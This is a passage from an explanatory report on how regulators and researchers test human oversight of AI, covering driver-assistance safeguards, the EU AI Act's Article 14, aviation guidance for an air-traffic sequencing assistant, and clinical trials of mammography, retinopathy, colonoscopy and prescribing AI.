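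In 2026, NHTSA stepped up a separate investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in glare and other poor visibility, after nine reported crashes. Movemnt reports that this could lead to a recall of over three million vehicles. Poor visibility is particularly hard for a human-AI team because the conditions that impair the cameras may also impair the driver's vision.

### Rating the safeguards

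The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published the first ratings of attention safeguards in March 2024. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Both Tesla systems were rated poor, but they were running software from before the recall.

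To test driver monitoring, IIHS engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. When testing hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. No system responded correctly in every test. The Mercedes-Benz had no camera watching the driver, and Ford's systems, which came close to passing, did not detect the foam block.

IIHS expects a car to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds after the driver disengages. It should also start slowing down within 35 seconds, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' system met all the emergency requirements. The best-rated system, Lexus Teammate, gave its alerts after four seconds and began slowing after 16.

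R171 is stricter than IIHS about timing but less strict about keeping the driver involved. IIHS wants the driver to start or confirm every lane change, which the newest UN amendments no longer require. It also marks systems down if their automated steering switches off when the driver makes a small correction, a design that NHTSA criticised in Autopilot.

Like the UN tests, these ratings measure how the car reacts to a driver who looks away on purpose. IIHS's engineers only pretended to be inattentive, so their tests could not show how long a driver whose mind had wandered would need to recover. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle assessor that has tried Tesla's system in the United States, told WardsAuto that drivers find it difficult to take over again after a long period of reduced engagement.

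### Do assisted cars crash less?

Tesla tells its critics that cars using its assistance crash less often per mile. In principle this is better evidence than a monitoring test, because a crash rate measures how the driver and the car perform together, including the effects of every takeover, good or bad. However, it is difficult to compare crash rates fairly.

NHTSA found that Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash. A car needs a mobile signal and a working antenna to report a crash, and Tesla usually receives data only when an airbag or similar device goes off. Airbags go off in 18% of crashes reported to the police in the United States. Comparing a car's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes could therefore make the car look more than five times safer than it is.

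Drivers also use assistance more on easy roads. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is one crash per 4 million km on motorways and one per million km on other roads, and that assistance makes no difference at all. If 90% of assisted driving and 40% of unassisted driving is on motorways, the crash rates per million km are

assisted: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325

unassisted: 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.70.

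Assisted driving appears to more than halve the crash rate, although it has no effect.

Newer cars with better brakes and sensors can distort the comparison in the same way. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions data from the most recent Tesla models without the system, and using that data as the baseline removes much of the difference between cars. The comparison would still need to match roads, weather and drivers. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in 2024 that there was little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

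### How to test takeover directly

An authority could require a test of how well drivers take over from the system. The testers would recruit ordinary owners, including some who had used the system for months and come to trust it. Each would drive with the system on for about an hour without incident, in a simulator or on a closed track, and then meet a hazard that the system does not handle. The testers would record where the driver was looking, when the driver braked or steered, and whether the car hit anything. A second group would meet the same hazard while driving without assistance, because attentive drivers sometimes crash too.

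The most useful result would be the failure rate among drivers the monitoring system classed as attentive. If many of them crashed, passing the monitoring test would be poor evidence that a driver was ready.

As with pilots, a test would need about 300 drivers without a failure to show that fewer than 1% fail. A company that arranged 13,000 customer rides could find 300 drivers, though a nuclear plant designer could hardly find that many crews. Drivers may be more alert on a test track than on their way to work, so the measured failure rate would probably be too low.

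Even a 1% failure rate could be too high if the car often needed rescuing. If it needed rescuing once every 10,000 km, for example, it would crash once every million km. The authority would therefore also need to know how often drivers rescue the car, and could ask for that figure in the annual report.

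## European rules on human oversight and aviation's guidance for AI

The European Union's AI Act will require that people can oversee every AI system it classes as high-risk. It lists what the overseers must be able to do but sets no test of whether they can. The EU's aviation regulator has begun to turn such duties into technical objectives that designers can check one by one.

A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. It is also high-risk if it has a safety function in a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess before sale.

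### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which ones to set up, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

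1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour.
2. Stay aware that they may rely on it too much. (The Act uses the term "automation bias".)
3. Interpret its output correctly.
4. Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, but wrong suggestions from the AI still lowered their scores.

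The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The second person catches more errors if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%, but if the same lookalikes fool both of them, the figure could be as high as 20%.

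*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised an early draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the final Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't say how much competence is necessary. Companies originally also had a broader duty to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Companies now only have to support their staff's learning and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

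### Who checks, and from when

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules had been due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

| Kind of system | Who checks compliance | Rules apply from |
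|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Authorities in each sector | Whenever the sector's rules adopt them |

A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider of biometric systems needs one unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards, while providers of the other Annex III systems always check their own compliance. The provider of an alert like Copenhagen's would therefore check its own, unless the alert also counted as a medical device. The Commission can later require outside assessment for more of these systems.

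Notified bodies also start from documents. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, they examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the oversight measures. They can require further tests, or run their own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. A notified body could therefore insist on a test of the human-AI team, but the Act does not oblige it to.

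Many systems will be exempt from these checks for some time. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. For example, a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14.

### Changes and monitoring after sale

A provider needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. (Medical regulators have developed this idea further.)

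This triggers re-certification for changes to the AI, but not for other changes to the team. If a deployer doubles the number of cases each overseer has to review per hour, oversight may fail, but the provider does not need a new assessment because nobody has modified the AI system. An update that made the AI more accurate and its users less watchful could count as a substantial modification, because it would affect compliance with Article 14, but the provider would first have to discover the effect on users.

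*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still complies with the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight. This monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the article does not mention interactions with people.

The Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The template could fill much of the gap if it had fields for override rates, the number of cases per overseer and the results of regular tests with planted errors.

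Providers also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, though these reports can reveal an oversight failure only after it has done harm. The deadline is 15 days in most cases, 10 if someone has died, and two for widespread or especially severe incidents, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

### The technical standards

The Act leaves most technical detail to European standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a *harmonised standard*, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026 the European Union was still citing late standards as a reason for postponing the rules.

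One standard, EN 18286:2026, came out that month. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its design, testing, risk management and monitoring. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the standard is meant to help companies build human oversight into their systems and give them a presumption of conformity. But a well-run company can still make a product that its users can't oversee, so following the standard is no evidence that oversight works.

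A separate European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, is more relevant to human oversight and also covers logging and transparency. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14. The agencies and standards committees could still require tests with representative users.

Whether they do may depend on who writes the standards. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that providers increasingly set the standards for their own systems. The group behind EN 18286 included regulators, academics and civil society groups as well as AI providers. Still, providers have an interest in a standard they can meet by adding a button to the system and a page to the manual, since a study with hundreds of users costs far more.

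### Can documents show that oversight works?

The table lists what a provider could establish about compliance with Article 14 from documents and design features alone, and what would require a test.

| Overseers must be able to | Documents and design can show that | A test with users can show whether |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | The manual describes its limits | Users can tell when it is likely to fail |
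| Stay aware of automation bias | The training mentions it | Users reject wrong outputs |
| Interpret the output | The screen explains it | Users draw the right conclusion |
| Override it | The control exists | Users override wrong outputs and accept right ones |
| Stop it | The system halts safely | Users notice the problem and stop it in time |

Documents alone can show that oversight is impossible. If they show that people have no way to reject a system's output, the system fails and no experiment is needed. But the features in the middle column are not enough to show that oversight works. On paper, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override and stop the automation, yet two crews lost control.

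Some critics think the duty itself is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. Green argues that such policies can do harm, because an agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by putting a person formally in charge, and then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

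The experiments support part of this, since even very experienced radiologists often made mistakes when the AI did. But oversight doesn't always fail, because people who were better than the AI at a task, such as classifying birds, improved on its results. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the task, the AI and the design, and testers can measure it in each case.

The best reply to critics of the oversight duty is that without it, a provider could sell a high-risk system that gives its users no explanation and no way to stop it. If the law also required a test, a provider whose system failed would have to redesign it, limit its use or withdraw it. Green proposes something similar. An agency would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and the public would have to be able to review that evidence. The two sides therefore disagree less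 about testing than about what the law should allow when no test has been done.

However, this reply defends requiring human oversight that has been tested, and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a test. Its word "effectively" gives authorities a basis for demanding one, because a provider can hardly know that oversight is effective without trying it. If authorities accept documents instead, Green's criticism will apply to much of what the Act covers.

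### Aviation's levels of AI

The European Commission has to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but those requirements do not apply directly to aircraft or air traffic control. Aviation's existing authorities keep their powers. The Omnibus added the Commission's duty to seven more articles of aviation law, according to the legal guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

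The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for the technical work. Its guidance divides AI applications into three levels, each with two parts. Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is human-AI teaming and level 3 is advanced automation. The table is based on the descriptions in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026), a study led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR.

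| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supplies and analyses information | Takes every decision |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Takes advice |
| 2A | Proposes a solution and carries it out under direction | Approves it or chooses another |
| 2B | Chooses solutions and carries them out | Supervises and overrides |
| 3A | Takes all decisions within set limits | Steps in if the AI asks |
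| 3B | Acts alone | Has no role |

These levels would be a useful part of a certificate's operating limits, because the evidence that a certifier needs depends on the person's role.

### Training data and human factors

Developers cannot trace a neural network's weights back to requirements the way they trace conventional code under DO-178C. EASA's guidance therefore adds *learning assurance*, which checks the data and the training process. Developers define the conditions in which the model has to work, such as the range of weather and aircraft types. They show that their data are accurate and cover those conditions, and they set some aside for testing. After training, they measure how well the model performs on the data they set aside. They test it again on its final hardware, because converting the model to run there can change its behaviour.

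EASA covers users separately from the AI component, in objectives on human factors and explanations. The system should tolerate its users' errors, and it should be able to recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one. Its explanations should be clear and unambiguous, and the designer should decide when to show them, considering how much time the user has.

These objectives are more precise than Article 14, but a designer can still turn them into a list of features. In the NLR study's example, the objective of clear and unambiguous explanations became a requirement that the screen "must show explanations", which a designer can meet without checking whether anyone understands them.

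EASA's guidance isn't binding. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out a general framework that later rules would apply to particular branches of aviation. In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues still described the existing objectives as preliminary.

Two industry bodies, the US-based SAE International and its European partner EUROCAE, are writing a standard to go with the rules (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). It is meant to give developers an agreed process for building and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning, as DO-178C does for conventional software. It was still a draft in 2025.

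### An assistant for the tower at Alicante

Stroeve and colleagues tested their assessment method on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for air traffic controllers at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. Controllers there have to fit departures between arrivals. If an arriving aircraft is faster than expected, there may no longer be time for a departure before it lands.

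ISA uses a machine-learning model to predict when each arriving aircraft will land, then a conventional optimisation program to work out the best order for using the runway. If the order should change, the numbers on the controller's screen blink, a magenta box marks the change, and a short message gives the reason, such as "BAW412 approaching too fast".

The controller accepts the new order by following it, or rejects it by clearing a different aircraft. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. No aircraft moves until the controller clears it by radio, so the controller keeps full authority, and the researchers classify ISA as level 2A. But a controller who looks away for ten seconds will return to a screen showing ISA's proposal as the current plan, so in this respect the role is closer to vetoing than approving.

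The assessment has seven steps:

1. *Set the scope and criteria.* The method covers ten areas of performance. The researchers used seven for ISA: safety, resilience, human factors, efficiency, accountability, responsibility and liability. The standard for comparison was how the tower works today.
2. *Describe the whole system,* including the people, their procedures and the other equipment.
3. *List what can vary,* such as the wind, the controller's reaction time, a change of shift or a sudden failure of ISA.
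4. *Build critical scenarios* from these variations.
5. *Assess each area* in those scenarios.
6. *Combine the results.* Each area is acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, or gets more than one rating if the evidence is too uncertain to decide.
7. *Improve the assessment* where the uncertainty is too great.

The results then go back to the designers, who change the system or move on to a more realistic stage of testing.

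In one critical scenario, ISA moves a departure ahead of an arrival while something near the runway distracts the controller. The controller then looks back at the screen, hesitates, and clears the departure as shown. By then the arriving aircraft is too close and has to abandon its landing. The danger is greater if ISA's estimate of the arrival time is also wrong.

In another scenario, ISA proposes letting the arrival go first, but the controller disagrees and clears the departure. The arriving aircraft may have to abort its landing if ISA is right, but if ISA is wrong, the controller has avoided a needless delay. A certifier could not tell which had happened by counting overrides.

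### What the assessment found

The researchers drew on several methods, which differed greatly in cost.

| Method | Who took part | Time | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 questions on safety | An expert and a moderator | Under 2 hours | Controllers might stop checking ISA's proposals |
| Hazard workshop | Three controllers, ISA's product owner and two specialists | One day | A false alert is worse than a missed one |
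| Review against 95 human-factors requirements | The designers and specialists | One day | ISA gives no estimate of its own uncertainty |
| Simulator sessions | Eight controllers | About 90 days, including preparation and analysis | ISA is useful as a safety net |
| Interview about responsibility | A company director | Half a day | There is no plan yet for learning from AI incidents |

In the hazard workshop, participants went through ISA's operation and asked what would happen if each step failed, came late or went differently. They thought the controller would probably spot a fast arrival that ISA missed, though perhaps a little late. A false alert worried them more because it could lead to a dangerous order. The controllers suggested using ISA only some of the time to keep their skills.

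In the simulator sessions, each controller learned to use ISA and then worked through a long scenario with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. The controllers liked the explanations and the warnings of possible conflicts, but they found ISA rather cautious and sometimes inefficient, and some wanted more time to react. A version that adapted to each controller's style might be more efficient, but the researchers warn that it could also be less safe and make teamwork harder.

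By the end, safety, resilience, human factors and accountability were tolerable or acceptable, but responsibility and liability might still be unacceptable. Green's worry about blame applies here, because a controller could be legally liable for following bad advice from ISA, and nobody had defined what its developers were responsible for.

The researchers concluded that ISA was not ready for testing in a real tower. They rated it on a nine-level scale of human readiness, which measures how ready a technology is for its intended users. ISA had completed level 5, which involves testing prototypes in simulations of part of the job. Certification mostly concerns level 8, by which time representative users have tested the finished system in real operations. Article 14 has no such scale, and adding one would make it much harder to certify oversight from documents.

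### The missing test

Nobody tested whether controllers notice when ISA is wrong, although the hazard workshop had recommended it. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that this test still has to be done. The human-factors requirement on overriding the AI leaves open whether the controller will notice a failure. ISA passed it because the designers answered that the controller "always has the final say" and can override ISA after noticing that it is failing.

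The review also excused some unmet requirements as inessential because controllers constantly supervise ISA. It relied on controllers to make up for gaps in the design before anyone had measured how well they supervised. Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots in the same way. Unlike Boeing's assessment, the NLR study lists over-reliance as an open risk and recommends planting wrong proposals in future simulations.

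Eight controllers would be too few for that test. Even if all eight caught a planted error, the true miss rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. As with nuclear crews, lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 controllers, all catching the error.

The arrival-time model has a similar gap. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings, and the controllers then tried ISA in a simulator. If the simulated traffic lacks the odd winds and unusual aircraft of real operations, neither the training nor the test will reveal the omission. Stroeve and colleagues recommend testing the model on real data. They also suggest running a computer model of the whole runway many times to estimate how often aircraft would enter the runway when they should not. That estimate would depend on realistic figures for how controllers respond to wrong advice,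 so the test with planted errors should come first.

The method is unproven. The researchers have not compared it with other ways of assessing AI, and most of the results for ISA are judgements and opinions. They published no scores for controllers handling the same traffic with and without ISA, although current operations were meant to be the baseline. The method also excludes AI that keeps learning in use, because there would be no fixed version to assess. The researchers have not studied generative AI such as chatbots.

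## Medical AI and testing over a lifetime of use

Eight controllers tried the Alicante assistant in a simulator. Swedish researchers tested a breast-screening AI with more than 100,000 women in ordinary clinics. Medicine also has some evidence on what happens later, when developers update the software and clinicians get used to it.

### A team test before wide use

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this standard with using an AI's score to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

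The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | One or two radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
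| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Using one reader for every mammogram would have cut it by about 50%, so the great majority of mammograms must have had only one reader.

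The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They are the best available count of what the team missed. The researchers decided in advance that the AI arrangement would fail if its interval cancer rate could plausibly be more than 20% above the standard one. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed. An upper end of 21% would have given clinics a good reason to keep the second reader. The trial does not show that the AI arrangement reduces interval cancers.

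The researchers also ran a safety analysis partway through. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. A clear fall in the detection rate with AI would have been a reason to stop the study early.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because finding cancers that would never have caused harm also raises sensitivity. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists with AI thus found almost 80 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the others may have surfaced later, in which case finding them early is useful, but some might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the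 extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial had no AI-only arm and no planted errors, so it cannot show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. How well radiologists and the AI perform together matters more to a clinic deciding whether to adopt the system, but the trial's result applies to radiologists like those who took part. Wrong suggestions mislead inexperienced radiologists more often, so a certificate would have to state what experience radiologists need to use the system.

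### Good photographs and real clinics

A component test can leave out cases that clinic staff have to handle. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess. In a clinic, some photographs are not, and a nurse still has to decide what to do for the patient. A test that uses only gradable images cannot count those cases as failures. The chatbots in Bean's study had a similar advantage when they worked from complete descriptions.

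For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients screened in Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The AI system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image, and an ungradable image was a reason to refer the patient, so the procedure dealt with the bad photographs that the earlier test had left out. Given these results, the National Academies' description of the AI as unusable in Thai clinics is too strong for the programme as a whole.

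Watching nurses use a system for a few weeks costs far less than a trial with 100,000 women, so it makes sense to do that first. The developers should also decide beforehand what share of patients may leave without a usable result. If the clinics exceed that limit, the rollout should stop, however accurate the AI is on the remaining patients.

### When the AI changes

The Swedish researchers enrolled their last participant in December 2022 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026. They had used version 1.7 of the software, and there is now a version 2.1. Any long trial of AI is likely to produce results for a version that is no longer the latest.

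*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a model on past mammograms. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Under the Swedish rule, it would send more cancers to two readers. That should help, but measuring how much requires testing the radiologists and the model together.

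An AI's surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. They then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence anyone's care. This let them discover, before any patient depended on it, that the new data differed enough from the old to require resetting the AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram.

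The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. A manufacturer includes a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes three parts, which for a hypothetical mammography AI might look like this:

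1. *The planned changes.* The manufacturer will retrain the model on images from a new make of scanner.
2. *The method for developing, testing and releasing them.* The new version must find at least as many cancers as the old one, with no more false alarms, on 5,000 mammograms that the developers did not use in training.
3. *An assessment of their impact.* Retraining might make the model worse on images from older scanners, so the test set will include enough of those to reveal a decline.

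Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that the guidance also covers which kinds of change are suitable. The EU's AI Act has a simpler version of this idea.

This solves much of the problem that NuScale would have had with an AI adviser, because nobody has to repeat the whole approval for each version. If a new version fails the test in the second part, the manufacturer keeps the old one in service.

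However, all three parts concern changes to the device. A manufacturer could test each version on stored images without involving a radiologist, and so fail to notice if users of a more accurate AI stop looking for its mistakes.

A manufacturer could deal with this by adding users to the test. One group of radiologists would read a set of cases with the old version, and a similar group would read them with the new one. The set would include cases that the new version gets wrong. If the second group caught too few of those errors, or found fewer cancers overall, the manufacturer would hold back the update. Such a study would take weeks instead of the years needed to repeat the Swedish trial.

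A plan for changing the device also does not apply when only the users change. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how users' interactions with a device affect its performance over time, but the request does not require manufacturers to measure anything.

### When the clinicians change

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marked possible growths on the screen and switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

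*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well doctors worked without AI before and after it was introduced. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

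The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI during colonoscopies.

But the researchers did not randomise when doctors began using AI, and the centres' workload also changed that winter. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work could explain the fall. Busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which can strongly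 affect how many adenomas they find.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall in detection persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remained.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This is also lower than the 28.4% before the AI arrived, though the difference could be chance. If the AI helped and only unaided work had suffered, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%. Something may have lowered detection on both kinds of day, such as the workload, the mix of patients, or doctors becoming less careful even with the AI on. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per unaided examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before the AI arrived to 0.063 after.

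The study therefore gives good reason to look for loss of skill, but it is weak evidence of how large that loss is. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors would start with AI and others without, then swap after a few months. An unusually busy winter would then affect both groups equally.

If the loss is real, it also distorts tests of human-AI teams. The Polish AI seems to have raised detection to 25.3% from the unaided rate of 22.4% in the same months, but the rate before the AI arrived was 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy overstated its benefit because the doctors in the comparison group had already got used to it. Zhou considers this claim hard to support without examining how each trial worked.

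Zhou also cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial in routine practice found no gain (40.1% with AI and 41.8% without), and the unit did not keep the system. A certifier can avoid part of this confusion by measuring how well people work alone before any of them uses the AI.

### How long a clinic would take to notice

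Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its doctors' unaided detection has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. It compares a period before the AI with an equally large one after. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The number of examinations it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820.

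The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A clinic that does 1,000 colonoscopies a year would need about ten months after introducing the AI. By then, doctors would have missed adenomas in about 49 patients whose adenomas they would previously have found, and the clinic would still have a one in five chance of not noticing the decline.

The time depends heavily on what the clinic compares.

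| Comparison | Unaided examinations needed after the AI arrives | Time at 1,000 examinations a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 6 points, equal periods | 820 | 10 months |
| Same fall, old rate known precisely from years of records | 420 | 5 months |
| Fall of 3 points, equal periods | 3,400 | Almost 3½ years |
| Fall of 6 points, AI switched off in one examination in five | 820 | About 4 years |

The last row is the most realistic for a clinic that likes its AI. If the clinic uses the AI for every patient, it has no unaided examinations to count and will never detect the fall. Detecting it in one doctor who does 200 unaided colonoscopies a year would take about four years, so this method can reveal a problem across a clinic but is too slow to identify the doctors responsible.

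If the clinic tested each month's figures separately at the 5% level, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten months. Pooling figures from several clinics is better than checking more often. Clinics could also have doctors examine recorded colonoscopies without AI once or twice a year. Everyone would see the same recordings, so differences between patients would not affect the comparison, though doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual.

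The right response to a fall in doctors' unaided skill is not obvious. Switching off the AI would leave patients with doctors who have become worse at working without it. The clinic should first introduce regular practice without AI, and perhaps a rule that only doctors who pass an unaided test may work when the system is down. It should stop using the AI if the team's detection rate drops below the rate doctors achieved before the AI was introduced. The Polish figures may show such a drop, but the evidence is too thin to say so with confidence.

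### Prescribing in stages

Utah lets companies try AI that would otherwise conflict with state rules, in exchange for close monitoring. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne.

The AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

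The doctor's role thus changes from approving to supervising, so each stage tests a different team. The first stage can show how often a doctor agrees with the AI, but not how quickly a doctor who reviews cases afterwards would spot a bad prescription and reach the patient.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Utah's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), requires the company to follow its safety protocol and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm. But Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

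Two other Utah pilots let AI renew existing prescriptions, with different criteria for moving to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce set numerical pass marks for Legion, a company that renews psychiatric medicines. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions on the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and with more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

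The first of these pass marks separates good systems from mediocre ones fairly well. With 250 requests, it allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% about 13% of the time.

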